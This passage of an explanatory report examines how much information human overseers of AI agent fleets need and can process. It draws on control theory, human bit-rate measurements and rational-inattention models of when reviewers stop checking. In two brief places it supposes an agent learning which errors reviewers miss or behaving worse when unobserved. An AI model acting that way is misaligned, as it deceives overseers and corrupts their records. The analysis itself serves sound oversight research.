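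Sahai and Mitter also calculate how tightly the overseer can hold each error. If fresh disturbances fall within a range of width Ω and the channel carries R bits per error per step, the smallest range that the overseer can guarantee has width Ω / (1 − λ2⁻ᴿ). For errors that double every minute, and ignoring the complication that bits come in whole numbers, the formula gives:

| Bits per error per minute | Total for 1,000 errors, bits per second | Guaranteed range, as a multiple of Ω |
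|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 16.8 | 145 |
| 1.1 | 18.3 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 2 |

An overseer who receives barely more than the minimum information can keep errors from growing without limit but must tolerate large ones. Receiving twice the minimum reduces the range of errors to twice the width of the disturbances.

The total depends heavily on the growth rate. If the errors grow by 10% a minute instead of doubling, the overseer needs about 138 bits a minute, or 2.3 a second. If they double every hour, the overseer needs 0.28 bits a second. Errors that fade by themselves add nothing to the total.

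The information an overseer needs also depends on how the agents' errors are related, so it can't be determined from the number of agents alone. Suppose all 1,000 errors are fixed multiples of a single mistake, such as a wrong exchange rate that every agent uses. Then there is only one unstable mode, and the minimum for all the errors together is 1 bit a minute. Connections between agents can also make errors grow that would otherwise stay the same size. Suppose two agents' errors would be constant if each worked alone, but each agent adds half of the other's error to its own at every step. The sum of the two errors then grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, while their difference halves, so the overseer needs at least log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, bits per step.

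### Why average capacity is not enough

The volume argument assumes that every bit arrives intact and on time. Shannon's channel capacity also applies to noisy channels, but it is an average rate that engineers approach by accepting long delays. Delays do little harm when someone downloads a photograph, but in a control loop the error grows during the wait, so correcting it takes more information than it would have a minute earlier.

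Sahai and Mitter show this with an extreme case. An error again grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. The channel carries reports of the error's exact size, to unlimited decimal places, but loses half of them at random. Its capacity is infinite because a single number with unlimited decimals can contain any amount of information. Whenever a report arrives, the overseer cancels the error completely.

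The danger comes from runs of lost reports. The chance of losing k reports in a row is 0.5ᵏ, and over that run a disturbance grows to 1.5ᵏ times its original size. Their product, 0.75ᵏ, shrinks as k increases, so the average size of the error stays bounded. But the average squared error depends on (1.5² × 0.5)ᵏ = 1.125ᵏ, which grows without limit. Ten losses in a row happen about once in a thousand times, and by then the square of a disturbance is more than 3,300 times larger. The channel is good enough if damage is proportional to the error. Despite its infinite capacity, it fails if damage rises with the square of the error, as it might when one large financial loss bankrupts a company that could survive many small ones.

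Sahai and Mitter therefore define a stricter measure, anytime capacity. The receiver keeps updating its estimates of all past messages. A channel has anytime reliability α at a given rate if the chance of any remaining mistake in messages at least d steps old is at most K × 2^(−αd), for some constant K. The anytime capacity C_any(α) is the highest rate at which the channel has that reliability. To keep the average of |x|^η bounded, where η expresses how steeply damage rises with the error, the channel must satisfy

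C_any(η log₂ λ) ≥ log₂ λ.

A channel with slightly more than this rate and reliability is enough if the sender can see which messages got through. In the example, the chance that a report is still missing halves at each step, so α is 1. That is high enough to bound the average size of the error, which requires 0.58, but too low to bound the average squared error, which requires 2 × log₂ 1.5 = 1.17.

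The order of messages can also matter. In the second part of their paper, Sahai and Mitter consider two errors that share a channel. One grows by about 27% per step and the other by about 4%, so controlling both takes 0.39 bits per step. The channel sends one bit per step but loses 40% of them, which leaves an average capacity of 0.6. The goal is to keep the average cube of each error bounded. If the sender transmits bits in order of arrival, the channel can carry only about 0.38 bits per step with the reliability that the faster error requires, and control fails. With the same channel and the same total amount of information, control succeeds if the sender always gives priority to bits about the faster error. A review team that handles alerts strictly in order of arrival could fail in a similar way, even with spare capacity on average.

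The information requirement is stricter when an overseer's corrections have a maximum size, because once an error outgrows the largest correction, later information can't help, however accurate it is. Sahai and Mitter conclude that in this case the channel has to carry log₂ λ bits per step with no chance of error after some fixed delay. Many overseers of AI agents probably have such a limit, since a company can refund only so much money and keep only so many backups.

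Rare, very large disturbances require a different kind of message. Kostina and colleagues design a controller that usually receives only the error's sign, on the assumption that the error is within its expected range. Occasionally, the controller's one bit instead indicates whether the error is still in that range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever wider ranges until it finds the error. These checks replace some routine information, but without them the controller could go on making small corrections to an error that had already left the range.

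### From linear systems to organisations of agents

For a fleet of AI agents, the growth factor would be how many times larger an uncorrected error becomes in a given time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ways this could happen, including contamination, in which an agent stores something wrong and reuses it later, and cascades, in which one error influences several later events. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a shared database, each wrong entry leads to an average of half a new one per hour, and none disappear. The number of wrong entries then grows by a factor of 1.5 an hour. If no other agent uses the wrong price, the growth factor λ is 1 and the error adds nothing to the sum.

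The data-rate theorem counts only errors that grow, so the information it requires depends on the growth factor rather than the amount of activity. A fleet of agents could take millions of actions a day and need little observation if its mistakes fade quickly. The amount of activity does matter when an overseer has to judge each action, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that activity compounds with the number of agents and can outpace human review.

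Researchers have measured few of the necessary quantities. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests tracking how long an agent keeps a wrong piece of information, how often later steps use it, whether anything retracts it, and how long detection takes. The published figures it cites mostly describe how much people review. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation. READY, which measures how much oversight systems need, compared two systems with almost the same accuracy without human review and found that they needed review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same reliability target. Neither set of figures includes a growth factor or the number of bits that a review provides.

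*Minimal Oversight* (2026) comes closer. It proposes recording results before and after correction wherever one part of a system delegates work to another, and using those records to estimate how performance drifts. Its theory assumes that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, that every outcome is either right or wrong, and that agents don't adapt to the reviewer. An agent that learned which errors reviewers miss would violate the last assumption, and the records could then make performance look better than it is.

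How many useful bits people receive is just as uncertain. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers who supervise agents use plans to follow what an agent is doing, rely on test results instead of checking the code, and skim most of the rest. A test that passes or fails provides at most one bit, and much less if it nearly always passes. One bit per step can be enough, as it was for an error growing by 50%, but the bit has to concern the error that is growing.

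The channel may also change with the load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes reviewers who trust automated outputs too much or approve requests by reflex after seeing too many. In the theorem's terms, the channel becomes noisier when there are the most errors, but the standard results assume that its properties stay fixed.

The largest obstacle is that organisations aren't linear. In a linear system, an error of £1 and an error of £1 million grow by the same factor, so a growth rate measured at one size holds at every size. With real agents, losses might grow quickly at first and stop when an account is empty, or stay small until enough agents rely on the same false record. Kawan and Yüksel explain that similar methods can hold a linear system near a point, keep it inside a chosen region and stabilise it from any starting state, but that these are fundamentally different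 problems in nonlinear systems.

The theory extends beyond linear systems. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) characterises the data rate needed to keep an uncertain system inside a set of acceptable states, which is close to what an overseer wants. As with Ashby's law, however, applying the result to a company requires a detailed description of its agents, in this case including how each action changes their states. Someone would have to update this description whenever the company replaced a model or changed a permission. Without it, multiplying the number of agents by an estimated growth rate gives a figure in bits per second, but nobody can say whether oversight would fail below that figure.

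## How much information can a person process per second?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of tasks ranging from typing to memorising playing cards, and puts the rate of human thought and action at roughly 10 bits a second. Whether this figure can serve as an upper limit on oversight depends on what Zheng and Meister count as information.

### Counting the bits in behaviour

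An observer could describe one second of a person's behaviour in endless detail, and the finer the description, the higher its entropy. Recording a scratch of the toe to the nearest micron produces more bits than recording it to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by fixing a task and counting two actions as different only if the difference matters for the task. The information in one second of behaviour is then

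I = H(A) − H(A|C),

which is the mutual information between the person's action A and the context C. For a typist, the context includes the manuscript and everything typed so far. The remaining uncertainty, H(A|C), counts as noise. A typist who makes no mistakes has no such noise, because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. If all 32 keys of a small keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits. English is far more predictable than that, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that it has only about 1 bit of entropy per character. The calculation is therefore

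2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes the same result as a choice among about 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second, which is about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) cites an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits a second.

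Zheng and Meister apply similar reasoning to other activities:

| Activity | Bits a second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in five minutes |
| Choice reactions | About 5 | Pressing the key for the lamp that lights up |
| Tetris | About 7 | Placement of each piece |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| StarCraft, a video game | 10 | Commands by a professional player |
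| Laboratory motor tasks | 10–12 | Distance and precision of movements |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | About 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Letters taken in per glance |
| Object recognition | 30–50 | Drawings named after a brief look |
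| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Information per syllable times speaking rate |

The cube and card tasks test whether slow finger movements cause the limit. A competitor inspecting a Rubik's cube hardly needs to move, but still takes in only about 12 bits a second.

### Why "about 10"?

The highest entries in the table are about ten times the lowest, so "about 10 bits a second" gives only the order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister call many of their numbers rough estimates, probably reliable to within a factor of two. That is precise enough for their purpose of contrasting behaviour with the senses. The cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so a person acts on roughly one bit in 100 million. The gap to explain would still be enormous if the rate for behaviour were 40 bits a second.

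Some of the high estimates can be discounted. The figure for speech, for example, includes redundancy, so the true rate is lower. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second at the level of words, compared with 39 at the level of sounds.

Zheng and Meister assume that a reader's eye rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, or between 340 and 540 words a minute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a typical speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which comes to about 20 bits a second by the same method.

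The object-recognition figure comes from an experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two of them. Choosing one noun from about 1,000 takes 10 bits, so naming two drawings takes 20 bits, which over half a second is 40 bits a second. But this calculation counts only the time the drawings were visible and leaves out the time people needed to name them.

Some of the lower entries look too low. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume up to 36 equally likely placements and three or four pieces a second, which would give 16 to 21 bits a second instead of 7. Their own calculation for a StarCraft champion at the height of battle gives 16.7. These differences hardly affect a comparison with a billion bits a second, but they matter a great deal in judging whether a reviewer can cope with 15.

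### The laws of Hick, Hyman and Fitts

The figure for choice reactions comes from experiments in the early 1950s, when psychologists began applying Shannon's theory to people. In 1952 Hick had participants watch between two and ten lamps, which flashed in random order, and press the key that matched each flash. Reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 using bits as the unit and found a straight line, now called the Hick-Hyman law:

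T = a + b × H.

T is the reaction time, H is the entropy of the choice, a is the time every response takes regardless of the number of options, and b is the extra time per bit. For n equally likely lamps, H is log₂ n. At 5 bits per second, b is 0.2 seconds, so going from two lamps to eight raises H from 1 bit to 3 and adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time.

Fitts studied movement in 1954. His participants moved their forearms rapidly between small target areas in four different tasks. Fitts's law gives the time M that a movement takes:

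M = a + b × log₂(2D/W),

where D is the distance to the target and W its width. The logarithm measures difficulty in bits. A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and halving its width or doubling its distance adds one bit. As *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains, both laws multiply the information in a task by a measured time per bit.

Well-practised participants reached 10 to 12 bits a second in bursts of about 20 seconds. Pointing with a mouse is slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for the mouse, and less than half a bit a second for Brainfingers, a device that people control with signals from the body.

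In all these experiments, the participant can see the right answer. A lit lamp shows which key to press, or the target is in plain view. The two laws describe how quickly people act on an answer they already have, which is usually the easy part of a reviewer's job.

### Does the rate depend on the task?

The Hick-Hyman law suggests that people process information at a constant rate, so harder choices take longer. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) tested this idea on continuous movement. Eleven participants used a joystick to follow a target moving along a line. Across four conditions, the target ranged from fairly predictable to highly unpredictable.

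Someone who follows a regular target can anticipate its path and doesn't need to react to each new position. Lam and Zénon therefore separated prediction from error correction. They first estimated each person's delay between seeing a movement and responding to it, which was about 230 to 270 milliseconds for ten of the eleven participants. They then calculated how much information the target's position one delay earlier provided about the joystick's current position, beyond what the joystick's past positions provided. This quantity, a form of mutual information, measures the new information a person uses to correct errors.

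The rate at which people processed information ranged from 1 bit a second for the most predictable target to 12 for the least predictable. Lam and Zénon argue that predictable input takes the brain almost no effort to process, and that people put in more effort when it improves their performance. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they measured information, not effort, and a predictable target contains less new information to begin with.

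Zheng and Meister also distinguish the rate at which someone processes information from the highest rate that person could achieve. A typist who copies a page containing only the letter "e" conveys almost no information, however capable the typist is. Lam and Zénon's results therefore contradict the idea of a constant rate but not a ceiling of about 10 bits per second. For the same reason, a low rate doesn't show that a reviewer is overloaded or inattentive, because the agents may be behaving as expected.

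### Unconscious control

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times, although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second" in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that most of the central nervous system's neurons take part in unconscious control of movement, and that this control accounts for most of the information a person processes.

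Zheng and Meister answer a different objection in their original paper, that the brain unconsciously absorbs large amounts of visual detail. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180. Even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they acquired only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This answer is reasonable for learning from images, but it doesn't cover a person regaining balance.

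Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, gives a better defence of the 10-bit figure, which is that it counts only choices that change the outcome of a task. When someone solves a Rubik's cube, the choice of which face to turn counts, but the small adjustments of grip and muscle that carry out the turn don't count separately. This defence works less well when someone trips, because a wrong small adjustment can make them fall.

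Sauerbrei is probably right that 10 bits a second is too low for human behaviour as a whole. But his objection matters little for a reviewer reading an agent's log, because that work is slow and conscious. It might matter for someone who steers a drone by hand and corrects for gusts without thinking.

### Verdicts and evidence

The simplest way to estimate a ceiling on oversight is to divide the figure of 10 bits a second by the information in a verdict. If a reviewer rejects 1% of actions, each verdict has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the reviewer could give about 120 verdicts a second. If the reviewer rejected half of the actions, each verdict would carry a full bit and the ceiling would fall to 10 a second, which is still too fast for anyone to review actions responsibly.

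The Hick-Hyman law explains part of the mistake. Every response takes at least the fixed time a, however little information it carries. If a is 0.2 seconds, a reviewer who responds to one case at a time can't press a button more than five times a second. The larger mistake is to count only the information in the reviewer's responses and leave out the evidence the reviewer has to take in before giving a verdict.

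A reviewer reading a 10,000-word log of what an agent did would need about 42 minutes at 240 words a minute, which is close to the typical speed for non-fiction. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, the log contains about 50,000 bits, so the reviewer would take in about 20 bits a second. The verdict based on the log would contain 0.08 bits.

*Leverage Laws* (2026) separates the two directions in a formula for the time that an exchange between a person and an agent takes:

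t = αI/ρ_in + (1 − α)I/ρ_out.

In this formula, I is the total information exchanged, α is the share that goes from the person to the agent, ρ_in is the rate at which the person can express it, and ρ_out is the rate at which the person can take in what the agent sends. In the example, α is less than two parts in a million, so doubling the reviewer's speed at giving verdicts would save almost no time, while doubling their reading speed would save 21 minutes. The formula is meant to count only useful information. Much of a real log may be useless, but the reviewer often has to read it to find that out.

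The five reviewers in the earlier example spend two minutes on each case, which is enough time to read 480 words. If each of their 120 cases an hour came with a 10,000-word log, reading every log once would take 5,000 minutes of reviewer time per hour, which would require 84 people working without a break.

The 42 minutes are only a rough guide to how long a review takes. Logs full of code and error messages are probably slower to read than ordinary non-fiction, and the reviewer may also have to check whether the log is true, but they can skip 500 identical lines reporting success. A random 40-character identifier made of the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, by contrast, looks like one word but contains 160 bits. Memorising it would take about half a minute at the record rate for binary digits, so it makes sense to let software compare identifiers.

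Jiang points out that a few words can convey a great deal to someone who already knows the context. "Same fault as on Tuesday" may be enough for a reviewer who handled Tuesday's fault, but it is almost useless to a colleague who was on holiday. The 10-bit figure also doesn't limit how much a single order can accomplish. "Undo everything since noon" takes a few seconds to type and can reverse thousands of changes if the software supports it.

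### Using the figure for oversight

The figure is most reliable when AI output far exceeds what a person can process. If 200 agents each write 20 words a second, together they produce 20,000 bits a second at 1 bit per character, which is 400 times the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's table. One person couldn't read it all, even after any reasonable correction to the table.

When the required rate is close to human limits, the comparison depends on which activity resembles the overseer's job. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors that double every minute, the data-rate theorem gave a minimum of about 17 bits a second. Ordinary reading exceeds this rate, but the overseer would also have to send out corrections, and the best laboratory result for movement is 12 bits a second. One person would probably fail to control the errors by hand, but this is uncertain because 17 and 12 differ by less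 than the factor of two that Zheng and Meister allow for error. If the errors doubled every hour, the minimum would be 0.28 bits a second, which anyone could easily manage if they were watching the right errors.

Many of the measured rates are also too high to sustain for a whole working day, since they come from champions or from bursts of a few seconds. Giving a reviewer a second screen doesn't double the rate either. Zheng and Meister review evidence that people handle competing tasks one at a time. For example, a guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, and a driver checks the mirrors and the speedometer in separate glances.

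Nobody knows why the limit exists. Zheng and Meister found no convincing explanation in the brain's circuitry, so the figure comes from measurements and is not a proven bound like the one in the data-rate theorem. They predict that even with a brain implant, a person would communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits a second. Jiang considers it an open question whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that an implant could access.

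Minutes per case are a more useful measure than bits per second for planning a review team's work. A manager can time how long reviewers take to reach a sound verdict, including searching and checking, without first deciding how many bits the evidence contains.

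## How does a rational overseer divide scarce attention?

Five reviewers can't read everything that 200 agents do, so they have to choose which actions to examine and how closely. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that AI agents shift the problem of oversight from issuing commands to allocating attention. Economists study such choices with rational inattention, a model in which processing information takes effort, so a decision-maker must choose what to learn. Applied to oversight, the model gives an exact condition under which a well-informed overseer should approve an AI system's actions without looking at them.

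### Information at a price

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite Shannon capacity. Many later models replace this fixed limit with a price. The decision-maker then maximises

E[U(a,x)] − λ × I(a;x),

where x is the true state of affairs, a the decision, U(a,x) the payoff and I(a;x) the mutual information between decision and state. The price of a unit of information is λ. It may stand for time, effort or money. For someone who is already working at a fixed limit, λ is what a little more capacity would be worth, so it rises as the work piles up.

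The decision-maker is free to ask any question about the state. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), justify the entropy-based cost by imagining a series of yes-or-no questions with a fixed price for each. They prove that the best strategy follows the rule

P(a|x) = P(a) e^(U(a,x)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) e^(U(b,x)/λ).

P(a|x) is the probability of making decision a when the true state is x. The exponential term favours decisions that turn out well in that state, and a higher λ weakens its influence. P(a) is how often the decision-maker chooses a across all states, and works like a bias towards decisions that looked good beforehand. The denominator adds up the same expression for every available decision b, so that the probabilities sum to one. If λ is zero, meaning that information takes no effort to acquire, the decision-maker always picks the best option. If λ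 is high enough, P(a|x) equals P(a) and the decision does not depend on the true state.

Matějka and McKay also show that a rational decision-maker never uses attention to distinguish between cases that lead to the same decision. A reviewer who can only approve or flag an action would therefore try to find out whether something is wrong, but would have no reason to find out what the problem is.

### When is it rational not to look?

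Suppose a share q of an agent's actions are bad. The overseer loses M by approving a bad action, F by flagging a good one, and nothing otherwise. The overseer's strategy determines P(approve) and P(flag) in the choice rule, and it may leave one option unused. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) give the condition for this in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field. For each state, e^(U/λ) for the unused option is divided by the average of e^(U/λ) over the options in use. If the expected value of this ratio is no more than one, the option isn't worth using.

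An overseer who approves everything uses only one option. For a good action, flagging has the ratio e^(−F/λ), which is less than one because it would be a false alarm. For a bad action, the ratio is 1/e^(−M/λ) = e^(M/λ), which is greater than one. Approving everything is therefore optimal when

(1 − q) e^(−F/λ) + q e^(M/λ) ≤ 1.

Multiplying both sides by e^(F/λ) and collecting the terms in q gives

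q ≤ (e^(F/λ) − 1) / (e^((F+M)/λ) − 1).

With λ = F = 1 and M = 5, the threshold is 1.72/402, or about 0.43%. (The exponentials imply that λ is the price of a nat, which is about 1.44 bits.) If fewer than about one action in 234 is bad, the overseer does best to approve everything unseen. There is also an upper threshold, above which it is best to flag everything unseen. Both depend on M:

| Cost of a missed bad action, M | Approve all without looking if the bad share is at most | Flag all without looking if it is at least |
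|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 9% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.43% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 63% |

Once M is a few times larger than λ, each further increase in M of one λ divides the lower threshold by about 2.7. M counts only the harm that the reviewer bears. If a missed action does 10 units of harm but the reviewer bears only half of it, the threshold at which the reviewer stops looking rises from 0.003% to 0.43%, or about 150 times higher.

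### Better AI, less scrutiny

The threshold depends on the costs and not on the agent, so an agent can become reliable enough to fall below it. The overseer then stops checking completely. Before that point, improvements in the agent do surprisingly little to reduce the number of bad actions that get through. For 10,000 actions with λ = F = 1 and M = 5, the choice rule gives:

| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions | Caught | Missed |
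|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 964 | 36 |
| 2% | 200 | 158 | 42 |
| 1% | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, slightly more mistakes go undetected. The overseer examines each case until the chance that an approved action is bad is down to 0.43%, and this threshold is the same whenever the overseer checks at all. The better agent therefore saves the overseer effort. Fewer bad actions get through only when the agent is so reliable that the overseer stops checking.

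This behaviour is optimal if the overseer knows q. However, an overseer who stops checking stops learning about q, and wouldn't notice if a software update made the agent worse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that the number of error-free audits needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a threshold is about three divided by the threshold, or about 700 audits for a threshold of 0.43% and about 104,000 for 0.003%. The formula for the threshold treats each action as a separate problem and assigns no value to what today's check reveals about tomorrow's actions. An overseer who took this into account would keep checking some actions below the threshold. The formula also assumes that q doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking, which would be false for an agent that behaved worse when unobserved.

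### Two agents, one reviewer

Suppose one agent makes payments and another writes customer notices. One payment in 100 is bad, with a loss of 5 if missed, while one notice in ten is bad, with a loss of 1 if missed. With λ = F = 1, the error rate for payments is above their threshold of 0.43%, but the rate for notices is well below theirs of 27%. The reviewer should therefore give the payments some attention and approve every notice without looking at it, even though notices go wrong ten times as often.

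More work changes this division. If the reviewer's capacity is fixed and additional agents raise λ from 1 to 2, the threshold for payments rises from 0.43% to 3.4%, and the reviewer stops examining payments as well. This effect comes only from competing demands on the reviewer's time, since the payments are unchanged and the calculation leaves out fatigue.

People who supervise AI agents describe similar behavior. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and they saw less value in checking after repeated successes. One participant admitted being "more mindless" when rushed. Another would give an agent a programming task, look over a few functions and leave the rest of the code unread. These accounts fit the general direction of the model's predictions, but they don't show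 whether people stop checking at the right point.

### Tennis umpires and rare targets

A study of professional tennis offers field evidence of how people's mistakes change with the consequences of making them, although in this case the machine oversees the human. From 2006, players could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system could then publicly overturn it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' initial calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 matches with it. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so both groups have the same measurements.

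When Hawk-Eye could review their calls, umpires called more of the closest balls in. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. A likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call stops the rally. If Hawk-Eye overturns the call, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Within a match, umpires also became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned one of their "out" calls.

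The choice rule predicts this shift, since a heavier penalty for one kind of error should make it rarer and the other kind more common. But an umpire who saw the ball as well as before and simply leaned towards "in" would produce the same pattern, so evidence that attention changed would have to include a change in accuracy. An early version of the study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), reported that umpires made fewer mistakes overall and linked this to rational inattention. In the November 2026 revision, the error rate within 100 millimetres of the line is 1.1 percentage points lower under review, but the difference isn't statistically significant after controls. For serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points. The evidence for the shift towards "in" is also weaker when Almog and colleagues compare only tournaments observed both with and without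 review. The gap between the changes on the two sides of the line then shrinks from 14.5 points to 10.2 and is no longer statistically significant.

Searches for rare targets resemble oversight of a reliable agent more closely. In a 2005 experiment reported in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage X-rays for weapons. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Rational inattention predicts the direction of this change. In the example with M = 5, the overseer misses 0.2% of bad actions when half of all actions are bad, and 42% when 1% are. But the participants may have answered "nothing there" out of habit, after giving that answer many times in a row, rather than by weighing whether a closer look was worthwhile.

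Maćkowiak and colleagues argue by the same reasoning that institutions can under-prepare for financial crises and pandemics because rare events attract little attention.

### When accurate advice makes decisions worse

So far the overseer has had no help in judging individual cases. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that even accurate advice from an AI system can make the overseer's decisions worse, because it also changes how much the overseer investigates afterwards.

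In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may have one of three conditions. Leaving the patient untreated always has a payoff of 0.

| Condition | Probability | Payoff from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

When each unit of information reduces the payoff by λ = 1, the doctor investigates, then treats about 23% of patients. The average payoff is 0.364 before subtracting 0.244 for the investigation, which leaves 0.120.

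Now an AI system tells the doctor, without error, whether the condition is severe. The doctor treats the severe cases, which contribute 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the average payoff. Among the remaining patients, one in three has the mild condition and two in three would be harmed. The condition for leaving an option unused shows what the doctor does with them. For treatment it gives

(1/3)e^1 + (2/3)e^(−3) ≈ 0.94,

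which is less than one, so the doctor treats none of them and stops investigating. Without the advice, the corresponding sum was about 2.85. Patients with the mild condition, some of whom the doctor would previously have identified, now all go untreated. The average payoff falls from 0.364 to 0.300, or by 17.6%.

The doctor's net payoff still rises, from 0.120 to 0.300, because the doctor no longer spends effort investigating, but the patients bear the loss. When effort is measured by entropy, advice never lowers the decision-maker's net payoff, but Chen and colleagues give an example with a different measure in which both decision quality and net payoff fall.

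A monitor that reliably detected an AI agent's most dangerous actions could have the same effect on a reviewer, who might stop looking for the lesser faults they used to find while searching for dangerous ones. But Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states, such as a good action and a bad one. This holds for entropy and a wide class of other cost functions. The harm requires at least three states because it arises when advice about one distinction discourages the person from investigating another.

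Improving the advice doesn't necessarily help either. Whenever advice can do harm, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Making advice easier to interpret can also worsen decisions. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record how much people still test, search and verify after receiving advice, as well as what they decide. Their results are mathematical and assume that people interpret the advice correctly, so they don't show how often advice does harm in practice.

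### Does entropy measure effort?

The main objection to these calculations is that the entropy of a decision may have little to do with the work needed to make it. If one action in 35,000 is bad, the uncertainty about each action is only about 0.0003 nats. With λ = 1, an overseer could remove all of it for an average penalty of 0.0003 per action, which is why the threshold for M = 10 is so low. That might be realistic if a single question could clear thousands of actions at once, but not if a reviewer has to read a 10,000-word log to reach each verdict, since the log takes just as long to read when faults are rare.

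Laboratory experiments also count against the simplest versions of the model. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments that varied the reward for a correct answer. In one, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning a cash prize.

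| Points for a correct answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 95 | 75% |

If people had a fixed capacity and always used it optimally, they would have done equally well whatever the reward. Caplin and colleagues rejected this hypothesis for judging the colours of balls, recognising shapes and counting balls. They could not reject it for judging angles, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much with that task.

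Accuracy therefore rises with rewards, as expected if attention takes effort, but far less than the entropy model predicts. That model subtracts a fixed λ points from the payoff for each nat of information. For two equally likely answers and a reward of r, it predicts that a share 1/(1 + e^(−r/λ)) of answers will be correct. Choosing λ to match the 67% observed at 5 points gives λ ≈ 7.1, which implies more than 99% correct at 40 points, but participants got only 71% right. These figures are averages over many people, and a mixture of very attentive and very inattentive participants could flatten the curve. Even so, they give reason to doubt that raising the stakes for reviewers will improve their accuracy as much as the entropy model predicts.

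*Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice* (Woodford, 2012) models the limits of attention differently. It proposes that perception is as accurate on average as limited capacity allows, given the environment to which it has adapted. A reviewer whose perception worked this way might keep looking for last year's errors after a new AI model had started making different ones.

Lijo measures the cost of checking in minutes of searching. If a draft contains a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of not yet having found it decays exponentially. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and a defect that gets through costs c minutes later on. At the start of the search, each minute has a chance of about q/κ of finding a defect and so saving c − R minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if this expected saving is more than the minute spent, which means that the worker should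 not check at all when

q ≤ κ/(c − R).

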